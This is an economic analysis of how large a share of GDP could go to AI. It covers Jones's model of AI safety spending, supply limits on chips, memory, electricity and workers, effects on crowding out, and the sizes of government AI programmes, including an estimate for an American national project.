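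Jones's full model allows for the possibility that spending might not remove all of the risk. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best amount to spend is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other inputs. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of simulations and zero in 33%. Zero was best when the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

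These shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years' GDP and reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. By Jones's own valuation, eliminating all of the half of the risk that spending can remove is worth only about 0.6 years' GDP. The January 2025 draft appears to compare the full benefit with the cost of just one of the ten years of spending. If all ten years' costs count, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero, and spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.6%.

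This undermines the claim about most scenarios, but there is still a case for spending a lot if the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, the other baseline inputs stay the same and all ten years' costs are included, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. Valuing future generations would raise that amount further.

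The effectiveness of the spending is harder to estimate. The simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0% and 99% of the removable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. The range is wide because nobody has tried to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI safety. The first few billion would probably achieve much more per dollar than the last. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now, which could be true even if 1% of GDP is too much.

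Spending to reduce AI's risks would come on top of spending to build AI, so a country that spent 1% of GDP on each would need 2% in total. The two would also compete for some of the same researchers and chips. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A tax that raised 1% of American GDP, or $326 billion, from the five largest technology companies would equal about 40% of their planned capital expenditure for 2026. It would also reduce how much AI they could afford to build.

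## Can the economy supply what the money would buy?

Funding for an AI project has to pay for chips, memory, electricity, buildings and skilled workers. The supply of these grows slowly, so part of any sudden increase in spending goes to higher prices rather than to more of them.

Suppose a project spends 1% of American GDP, or $326 billion a year, and its budget then rises by 50% to $489 billion, or 1.5% of GDP. If the prices of the things it buys also rise by 30%, it can buy only 15% more than before (1.5 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 1.15). Its purchases would have cost $376 billion at the old prices, so the other $113 billion pays for the price rise.

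Much of that $113 billion would become profit for suppliers. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, earned 69% more profit in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier on 41% more revenue, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Extra profit transfers money without using steel or engineers' time. So when suppliers are short of capacity, a project's rising funding share overstates the growth in its use of the economy's resources.

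### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor from the most advanced production lines, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that feed it data, and packaging that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor production. They could therefore get more processors by outbidding phone makers, but there was hardly any HBM or packaging left to take from other buyers.

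Packaging capacity has grown quickly in response to spending. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI imply that TSMC's capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. 龙 reports that demand still exceeded supply in October 2026.

New processor factories take longer. TSMC expects a newly approved factory in Tainan, Taiwan, to start volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years after the announcement. Its second Arizona factory, announced in December 2022, will start production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC has had labour and compliance problems in Arizona, according to Fortune (2026).

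More money lets TSMC build more factories at once, but each one still takes almost as long to build. The company is working on about 20, compared with the usual four or five, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. TSMC also decides for itself how much to expand. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44% but left its capital expenditure plan at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. Goldman Sachs and UBS expect TSMC to spend $85–90 billion in 2027.

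Memory seems to be the tightest limit. The Korea Herald's *Why Korean memory giants aren't rushing to expand DRAM supply* says a new factory takes roughly three years. An industry analyst it quotes expects global capacity to make DRAM, the type of memory that includes HBM, to grow by only 4.8% a year until 2030. He expects AI infrastructure spending by the four largest cloud companies to grow by 38% a year until 2028.

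That comparison exaggerates the shortage of HBM, because manufacturers can switch production lines from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Samsung is reportedly adding HBM lines that could increase the number of wafers it processes by up to 18% by early 2027. Even so, analysts expect HBM supply to meet only about 60% of demand at the end of 2027 (Maruccia, *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*).

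Manufacturers' caution about expanding production limits AI companies' supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) more than price does. The whole HBM market was worth about $35 billion in 2025, less than a tenth of the five largest technology companies' capital expenditure, so they could pay double without much trouble. The manufacturers are cautious because Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix lost a combined 22 trillion won in 2023, when demand collapsed after they had expanded too much.

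Long contracts are a better way to get factories built than high prices, because they protect manufacturers against another collapse. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that AI companies are signing supply agreements for three to five years. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that the company is putting 60–70% of its capacity into such agreements, and that it expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last through 2028. A new project, including a government's, would therefore find most of the next few years' output already reserved. It could pay other buyers to give up their place, or a government could order manufacturers on its territory to serve its project first.

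Some investors worry instead that record spending will eventually lead to too much memory (Wang 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*). Because factories take three years to build, there can be a shortage now and a glut in 2028. A project that started during the glut would get far more memory for the same share of GDP.

### Electricity and builders

AI data centres already need tens of gigawatts of power, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Chips' computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so the power needed per dollar of chips has stayed roughly flat. A company that spends twice as much on chips therefore needs about twice as much additional power.

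Getting a grid connection can take longer than building a chip factory. The owner of a typical American power plant that opened in 2023 had applied for a connection almost five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Manufacturers of large gas turbines have also sold most of their output for the next several years.

More money helps with this limit because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI. A chip that draws 1,000 watts all year uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $700 a year, or $3,500 over five years. Nvidia's H100 chip cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, so five years of electricity would cost about a tenth as much as the chip. An AI company can afford to pay double for power from its own generators if that lets it start a year sooner. For example, Elon Musk's xAI ran its Colossus 1 data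 centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly on gas turbines at the site.

So far power shortages haven't stopped large sites from growing. Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. TSMC sent teams to the United States to check cloud companies' building progress and power supplies, and says it found them well prepared. TSMC has an interest in reassuring investors about demand, but it would also lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that customers couldn't power.

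Other electricity users can't absorb higher prices as easily. The clearest increase has been at PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM pays power plants to be available when demand is high. That payment rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the year after. PJM's independent monitor blamed data centres, including ones not yet built, for most of the first increase. Household bills rose much less, because these payments make up only part of a bill.

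*Week Ahead*, an outlook from the Dutch bank ING, calls electricity price spikes a key inflation risk and cites a prediction that AI will use 10% of American power by 2030. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that communities near planned data centres have protested about electricity prices and water. Such opposition could delay even well-funded projects.

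A single data-centre campus can cost more than $20 billion, according to ING's *AI monthly* (2026). Building one also requires electricians, pipefitters and engineers. *Week Ahead* points out that stricter immigration rules have worsened an existing shortage of these workers in the United States. An electrician's apprenticeship takes four or five years. Higher wages can attract qualified electricians from other building sites within weeks, but this leaves fewer at those sites.

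### How fast is computing capacity growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the supply of AI computing has grown very fast despite these limits. Its growth rates differ because some cover the chips sold in a single quarter and others cover all chips sold to date.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6 times |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | About 2.5 times |
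| Computing power of all chips | Since 2022 | About 3.3 times |
| Computing power of all chips | Year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Capacity of all chips to run AI agents | Year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |

The last row measures how many requests the chips could serve at once when AI agents work through long documents. This depends on the chips' memory and the connections between them, as well as on how fast they calculate. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that Nvidia's newest chips are especially good at such work. The estimated capacity of one GB300 chip is eight times that of the older H200, but in a test with the Kimi K3 model, the GB300 achieved only about half of its estimate.

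Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. The total can't keep growing 4.6-fold if additions grow only 3.3-fold. Nvidia's next step, from the GB300 to the VR200, should raise capacity per chip about 2.2-fold instead of eightfold.

The slowdown since 2023 doesn't prove that the industry has started to hit supply limits. Second Thoughts points out that before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips. An industry can make that switch only once. Epoch AI finds signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations.

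Computing power has so far become cheaper even as memory has become more expensive. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure is roughly doubling in 2026, while the computing power sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites an Epoch AI estimate that chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. The example of a 30% price rise is therefore realistic for memory or electricians, but not for computing power as a whole. Without the shortages, computing power would probably have become even cheaper.

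### Is AI crowding out other spending?

Crowding out is the fall in other spending when one large borrower or buyer drives up interest rates or prices. The memory market is the clearest case so far. In 2025, AI demand raised memory prices for companies that make phones, cars and game consoles, which buy from the same manufacturers as AI companies. Maruccia reports that some computer makers have started selling lower-performance machines, and that the memory maker Micron has closed its consumer brand, Crucial.

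Economists usually worry about crowding out, in which government borrowing leaves less money for companies. In reverse crowding out, companies' borrowing makes it more expensive for the government to borrow. Ma (2026), in *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, reports the argument that investors who buy corporate bonds have less money for Treasury bonds, so the government has to offer higher interest.

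ICICI Bank Research estimates that AI companies will issue about $500 billion of 20–30-year bonds in 2026, according to NDTV Profit. That is more than the US Treasury's net issuance of $424 billion of such bonds in 2025.

This estimate is probably several times too high. The $500 billion matches ICICI's forecast for AI debt of *all* maturities in 2026, so it seems to cover more than very long bonds. Only 23% of hyperscalers' bonds are "very long term". If the share is the same for other AI companies, AI companies' very long bonds come to about $115 billion, or 27% of the Treasury's figure. Even the full $500 billion is a quarter of the federal deficit in fiscal 2026.

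Interest rates have risen. The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* puts the ten-year Treasury rate above 5.3% in October 2026, its highest since 2002. That is about 1.2 percentage points above CBO's February forecast for the year. The article also reports that even Meta has had to pay more than 7% to borrow. Federal Reserve chairman Kevin Warsh has said that competition for capital from hyperscalers is real, according to Hindustan Times' *Why is Big Tech borrowing so much for AI*.

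But AI borrowing can explain very little of that 1.2-point gap if CBO's rule is roughly right that extra government debt worth 1% of GDP raises interest rates by 0.02 points. AI debt of $500 billion is 1.5% of GDP, so it would raise rates by 0.03 points if corporate bonds had the same effect as government debt. Business Standard's *How the AI borrowing binge helps drive US government bond yields* reports forecasts of more than $1 trillion of AI debt a year from 2027 to 2030. Four years of that would add about 0.25 points. The rule describes gradual changes, and a sudden increase in bond sales could have a larger effect for a while.

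AI borrowing isn't the main reason for higher interest rates, according to an FT Alphaville analysis cited in *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026). The war with Iran, high energy prices and the federal deficit are more likely causes. The Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market.

ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS also argues that no fixed pool of savings exists, because banks create new deposits when they lend, and that the scarce thing is investors' willingness to hold long-term bonds. That is a good objection to the simplest version of crowding out, but banks can't create electricians or memory chips. If few workers and factories are idle, AI projects still have to take resources from other uses, however they raise the money.

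AI may also raise interest rates without any borrowing. If investors expect AI to make the economy grow faster, they also expect the Federal Reserve to keep rates high to prevent inflation. Some analysts quoted by Business Standard think this explains part of the recent rise in rates.

Companies without links to AI don't seem to have lost access to the bond market. According to Hindustan Times, American companies issued $1.9 trillion of bonds through August 2026, 30% more than in the same months of 2025. AI-linked companies issued over $400 billion worldwide, about 90% of it from American companies. Subtracting that American share, about $360 billion, leaves about $1.54 trillion for other American companies, more than the roughly $1.46 trillion that all American companies issued in the same months of 2025. These other companies may be refinancing old debts instead of investing, so this doesn't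 show that their investment held up.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI investment displaces other investment. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, found that American spending on data-centre construction almost quadrupled from 2021 to 2025, while spending on other structures stayed flat. High interest rates and uncertainty about tariffs could also explain the weakness elsewhere. In that case, AI projects would be using capacity that was already idle and would have drawn fewer builders away from other work.

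The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in computers and software, American GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. But without the AI boom, he said, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, perhaps enough to replace about half of the growth it provided (Jacobs 2025, *Nearly all US growth in 2025 tied to AI*). This is an educated guess, but it implies that about half of AI's contribution to growth in that period came at the expense of other industries.

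### Buying the chips abroad

A country can spend a large share of its output on AI without making the chips itself. ING put American investment in data centres, computers and software at 5.6% of GDP in the second quarter of 2026, or 5.2% excluding imported hardware. Both figures include a lot of ordinary business software, so they aren't estimates of AI spending.

The difference of 0.4% of GDP looks too small to cover all imported AI hardware. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) puts American imports of servers, graphics chips and related parts at $24.3 billion in July 2025, four times the January 2022 level. At that rate, imports would total $292 billion a year, or 0.95% of 2025 GDP. The trade categories include some products unrelated to AI, and ING may have subtracted only the increase in imports above their usual level.

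Imports also reduce crowding out. When a country buys more from abroad than it sells, foreigners end up with more of its bonds, shares or bank deposits. Fortune reports that AI-related imports added about $200 billion to the American trade deficit. Unless Americans sold foreign assets to pay for them, foreigners in effect lent or invested another $200 billion in the United States, so American savers didn't have to provide that money. Foreign factories and engineers also produced the imports, so the work didn't take those resources from other American industries.

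Importing AI-related goods only works if the suppliers are willing to sell. Taiwan provided 53% of American imports of these goods in the Federal Reserve's July 2025 data. The American government has made buying easier by putting about 69% of these imports on at least one tariff exemption list.

Export controls have limited how much AI computing power China can buy. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it and its allies also restrict exports of the machines needed to make them. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that since 2022 about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone to China, including chips it makes itself, and 72% to the United States. Yet China's GDP is two-thirds of America's. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

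Chinese buyers can get around some of the restrictions by paying smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China as much computing power as 660,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A Chinese project could therefore spend 1% of GDP, but it would probably get much less computation per dollar than an American one.

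### When output grows

Growth increases what a fixed share of GDP can buy. The table shows 1% of American GDP in 2031, after five years of growth at different rates. The last column assumes that computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the long-run trend that Epoch AI reports.

| Real growth per year | 1% of GDP in 2031, in 2026 dollars | Computation it buys, compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|
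| 3% | $378 billion | 4.6 times |
| 10% | $525 billion | 6.4 times |
| 32% (Cotra's transformative AI) | $1,306 billion | 16 times |

At ordinary growth rates, better chips matter far more than a larger economy. The two contribute equally only in the last row, where output also doubles every 2.5 years.

A country could also put more than a fixed share of its new output into AI. With 3% growth, the American economy produces about $980 billion more than the year before. A third of that increase could raise AI spending by 1% of GDP in one year, while all other spending still grew by about 2%. With 32% growth, the extra output would be $10.4 trillion in the first year. The planner in GATE can justify such high investment partly because it can reinvest gains like these.

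So far AI has provided very little of this extra money. Panday and Gruenwald estimate that American GDP was about 0.5% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than it would have been if data-centre and related investment had followed its earlier trend. That is about $150 billion a year, and 1% of it is only $1.5 billion. Most of the increase came from building data centres, not from using AI to produce more, so it would disappear if the building stopped.

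Which sectors grow also matters. If AI mainly increased the output of software and legal advice, GDP would rise, but the economy would have no more electricians or memory factories. AI projects would have larger budgets but would spend much of the increase competing for the same electricians.

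## What have governments committed to AI, and what would a national project add?

Governments have committed much less money to AI than the large technology companies have. American federal AI research cost 0.014% of GDP in fiscal 2025, while the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend 2.2% of GDP in 2026. Some governments have announced far larger sums, but many of these are unapproved requests, loans or private investors' money.

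| Programme | Stage in late 2026 | Amount | Share of own GDP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal AI research | Funded for fiscal 2025 | $4.2 billion | 0.014% |
| US Genesis Mission | Pledged by federal agencies | Over $5 billion | 0.015% if spent in one year |
| US military AI infrastructure | Requested for fiscal 2027 | $46 billion | 0.14% |
| Chinese data-centre network | Reported in the press, not confirmed | $295 billion over five years | 0.27% |
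| EU's own part of InvestAI | Announced in February 2025 | €50 billion | 0.05% if spread over five years |
| South Korea's AI budget | Approved for 2026 | About 10 trillion won ($7 billion) | About 0.35% |
| Japan's support for AI and chips | Announced in November 2024 | ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) by fiscal 2030 | About 0.2% |

Each row is a whole programme that pays for many separate projects.

### American civil and military money

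The $4.2 billion combines two figures from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). About $2.4 billion went to research mainly about AI, and $1.8 billion to the AI-related parts of other research, such as the analysis of medical data. The military accounted for only $0.9 billion of the total. For 2026 the president requested $2.8 billion, a third less than the $4.2 billion, though the council notes that agencies tend to spend more than requested in high-priority fields.

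The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Officials compare it to the Manhattan Project, but it mainly applies AI to scientific problems. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, datasets and facilities.

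Some of the $5 billion is probably relabeled existing research money, because total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 (Kovac 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The president also wants to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which has funded AI research for decades, from $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). That $4.8 billion cut would be nearly as large as the whole Genesis pledge.

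Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for the department's Genesis work, or 0.0014% of GDP. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, but they will provide much of it as computing time and access to their models, so its value depends on how they price these.

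The military request is about ten times larger. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, most of which the government would own, and $2.9 billion for other AI work. A $29.5 billion initiative, apparently part of the $46 billion, would build secure data centres and fill them with AI supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* implies a GDP of $33.3 trillion, so $46 billion would be 0.14% of GDP, about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

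Congress probably won't approve this money soon. The $46 billion is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans hoped to pass by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November House Republicans said the package would fail without matching spending cuts (Santaliz 2026, *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0*). Democrats take control of the House in January. The House had adopted, by two votes, a plan with only $60 billion for defence (Mesa 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*).

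Senators have moved $69 billion of the package into the regular defence bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, drones and munitions among the priorities moved, but not AI infrastructure. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* reports that the AI programme's equipment budget was zero in 2025 and 2026, so the programme has no earlier funding to rely on.

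### China and other countries

China is preparing to spend 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of data centres, according to a Bloomberg report that Avcioglu (2026) summarises in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*. The government hasn't confirmed the plan, and officials may still change it. It would cost $59 billion a year, or 0.27% of China's 2026 GDP. Adding the power grid would raise the total to at least 5 trillion yuan, or about 0.68% of GDP a year.

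Most of the money would come from government bonds and state investment funds, with some from banks and private investors. State-owned companies such as China Mobile would run the centres and could charge for their use, so the state might recover part of the money. The plan excludes private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent. It also requires at least 80% of the technology to be Chinese, which limits how much computing the money can buy. The Standard's *China prepares US$295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* (2026) adds that China had already required new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips.

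China also buys shares in companies. Exame's *China prepara plano de R$ 1,53 trilhão para expandir data centers* (2026) describes a fund of up to 1 trillion yuan for technology start-ups and another of 344 billion yuan for chips. The start-up fund includes money from local governments and private investors, and over its planned 20 years it averages at most about 0.03% of GDP a year. In May 2026 the state's AI fund was planning to lead a funding round for the AI developer DeepSeek that could raise 3–4 billion yuan, or roughly $0.5 billion.

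South Korea's budget is the highest in the table as a share of GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's. But it covers training, the use of AI in factories and public services, and chips for researchers, so no single project gets close to 0.35% of GDP. Japan's plan covers semiconductor factories as well as AI. Only about ¥6 trillion of it is subsidies and similar spending, and the rest is loans, guarantees and investments that the government hopes to recover.

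Headline figures for government AI programmes often include private money. The EU presents InvestAI as a €200 billion programme, but companies pledged €150 billion of that. In February 2025 President Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, nearly 4% of the country's annual GDP. Almost all of the investment was to come from private and foreign investors. The United Arab Emirates promised €30–50 billion of it for a data-centre campus, so adding French and Emirati programmes together could count that money twice. President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project at the White House in January 2025, but private and foreign investors were to pay for it.

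### How big could an American national project be?

Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 how large a training run an American "AI Manhattan Project" could complete by the end of 2027. They assumed the government would start the project, combine private companies' AI resources, and spend about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or NASA did at their peaks. Shares of 0.4% and 0.8% of 2025 GDP were about $122 billion and $244 billion a year.

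Their calculation for the larger budget is:

**0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2×10^10 × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2×10^29 FLOP**

The terms mean:

- 80% of the money buys hardware.
- The project buys chips for three years, and each year's chips do 30% more computation per dollar.
- In the first year, a dollar buys a chip capacity of 2.2×10^10 operations a second.
- The final run uses all the chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds.
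- The chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed.
- Lower-precision arithmetic doubles that speed.

With $122 billion a year, the result would be half as large.

Berg and Ho also estimated how much computation the project could do with the chips that American companies owned or were likely to buy. They valued the existing AI hardware at $99 billion and projected purchases of another $230 billion a year. Together these would equal about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, which they calculated could do around 3×10^29 FLOP in 100 days. Under the speed assumptions from the first calculation, the same chips would do about 1.8×10^29 FLOP.

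Their headline figure of 2×10^29 FLOP is therefore reasonable. It is about 500 times the computation used for the largest model at the time, xAI's Grok 3, and 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4.

The $244 billion a year is close to the $230 billion that companies were expected to spend anyway. A government could therefore carry out a training run of this size mostly by taking over companies' chips, without adding much to total investment. If it also paid for the chips, much of its money would replace private spending.

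If the government used the cluster only for this run, the run would cost the full three-year budget of $732 billion, or 2.4% of one year's GDP. If the chips lasted five years and were useful for the rest of that time, the run's share of the cost would be about $40 billion, or 0.13% of GDP. Cotra's 1% ceiling for a single run is between these two figures.

### Would there be enough power?

Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power plants in 2027, and Berg and Ho thought the government could direct enough of that capacity to one place. They put the cost of the generators at about $8 billion, a small part of the budget. Another option was to expand the planned data-centre sites at Abilene in Texas and Homer City in Pennsylvania, and requisition electricity from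 nearby plants.

The figure of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. An H100 needs 1,275 watts including its share of the server, so 27 million of them would draw 38 gigawatts with 10% extra for cooling and other losses. Newer chips are more efficient, but they would have to be five times as efficient on average to bring the total down to 7.4 gigawatts. At the 40% annual improvement that Berg and Ho assumed, that would take nearly five years.

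The assumptions listed for the power estimate also include 40% utilisation. If the power figure was reduced in proportion, that was probably a mistake, because a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic still uses most of its maximum power. Without that reduction, the project would need up to 18 gigawatts, twice the new gas capacity assumed to be available. The project could still spread the run across several sites, but power would be a serious obstacle.

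Berg and Ho acknowledge other problems. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project but also cut off its chips, a sudden increase in demand could raise chip prices, and developers need time for smaller test runs before they risk a very large one. The 2027 date assumed three years of buying, and nobody has started such a project. A three-year project that began in January 2027 would finish at the end of 2029.

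### What would a state add to the companies' money?

The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, as much as Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. Another 0.8% of GDP would add $261 billion in 2026, or 36%, to those companies' planned spending. Memory and power are already scarce, so a good part of the added money would go to higher prices, and a national project would have to offer something besides money.

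At first, a national project would probably help most by combining rival companies' computers. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computation, even without new hardware. Training computation has been growing about fourfold a year, so the next generation of models would arrive about a year earlier. Companies might break competition law if they combined their computers on their own, but Congress could exempt them.

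The gain happens only once, and customers would lose the use of the chips. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle have revenue of about $469 billion a year. Closing all of them for 100 days would cost up to $128 billion in sales, or 0.39% of GDP. The real cost would be lower because many cloud services don't need AI chips, but the estimate shows why companies would demand compensation. A merged project would also lose the benefit of several teams trying different methods.

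**Faster permits and power** would help for longer. Federal agencies could approve sites on government land, and the Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders for equipment such as gas turbines ahead of other customers' orders. The Manhattan Project had a similar priority rating. Priority doesn't create more turbines in the short run, so a power company or factory would wait longer for its own.

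Compulsory orders work less well for chips, because the United States can't impose them on TSMC's factories in Taiwan or memory factories in South Korea. It would have to persuade the companies and their governments, or outbid other buyers.

**Patience with losses** is valuable in theory, because a government doesn't need a product to sell next year. If investors stopped funding private AI companies, it could keep a project going and buy unused chips cheaply. But American budgets are fairly short-term. Wilkinson quotes the Genesis Mission's director, Darío Gil, calling the mission a "decade-long endeavor", yet in late November its funding depended on a temporary budget due to expire on 11 December.

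### Should the government run the project?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI is AI that can match people across most mental work. The commission did not set a total budget. It proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority for their orders, so the programme would probably have relied on private companies.

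In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that the United States would have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and that Congress would provide trillions of dollars. He thought companies might merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, or work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, but he didn't expect outright nationalisation.

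Aschenbrenner gives several reasons for government control:

- AI much smarter than people would be a decisive military technology, so elected governments won't leave it to company executives.
- Private companies can't protect their models from Chinese intelligence services without the government's help.
- Companies that compete with each other may not slow down when a safety problem appears, whereas a single project with a clear lead could.
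- Only a government can negotiate and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

These are mostly arguments about security and control, and a government could act on many of them through regulation without paying for the computers. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow if AI improved dramatically within a year.

His funding prediction looks unlikely now, since Congress has refused $1.2 billion. But he also expected the government to react late and then very suddenly, as it did in the pandemic, when Congress approved more than 10% of GDP within weeks. Slow progress in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against his prediction, though sending money to households is much quicker than buying scarce chips.

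Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo is a better model. They have four main objections to a secret, military project:

- It would make people distrust AI. They compare this to nuclear power, which lost public support partly because people associated it with weapons.
- It would encourage a race to build power plants and data centres, which China does very well.
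- AGI would be useful in many fields, so a country gains most by spreading it through the economy.
- Knowledge of how to build AI has already spread too widely for one project to lock it up.

They would instead fund education, help for small businesses, safety research, shared data, energy and methods that companies neglect. They aren't arguing for a small programme, since they estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of GDP a year. The same share of 2026 GDP would be $130 billion a year, about 26 times the whole Genesis pledge.

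The main disagreement is over how much a short lead in AI is worth. Combining the chips might be worth the lost competition and public trust if a few months' lead could decide a war. But a secret project would put the money in the wrong place if the benefits come mostly from millions of people using AI well.

Chessen and Martell's case is strengthened by the fact that companies already pay for ever larger data centres but earn less from safety research and public education. But Chessen and Martell don't really solve the problem of stolen models. Their programme would fund better protection, but companies would still have to accept the restrictions that come with it.

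### Loans, contracts and public shareholdings

A government can also support private projects without running them:

| Arrangement | What the government pays first | If the project succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase contract | Nothing, or a deposit | It gets the product | It may lose the deposit |
| Loan | The full loan | It gets the money back with interest | It loses what the company can't repay |
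| Loan guarantee | Nothing | It may earn a fee | It repays the lenders |
| Shareholding | The price of the shares | It gets part of the profit | Its shares lose value |

Purchase contracts help a company borrow, because lenders can see who will pay. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed AI contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The contracts total at most $800 million, which is less than 5% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so government contracts would have to be far larger to affect how much these companies can invest.

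**Loans and guarantees** can support a lot of spending at a small initial cost to the budget. The Department of War requests $20 billion to cover the expected cost of lending to strategic industries, and it is authorized to lend up to $200 billion. That would be ten cents per dollar lent. If an AI company borrowed $10 billion on those terms, it could buy $10 billion of chips while the budget showed a cost of $1 billion. The funding share should count the full $10 billion as spending on AI, and only the expected loss as a lasting cost to taxpayers.

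The expected loss on AI loans is hard to estimate because many of them would fail at the same time if demand collapsed. If borrowers defaulted on half of a $200 billion portfolio and the government recovered nothing, it would lose $100 billion, five times what it had set aside.

**Public shareholdings** give taxpayers part of any profit. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already awarded the company.

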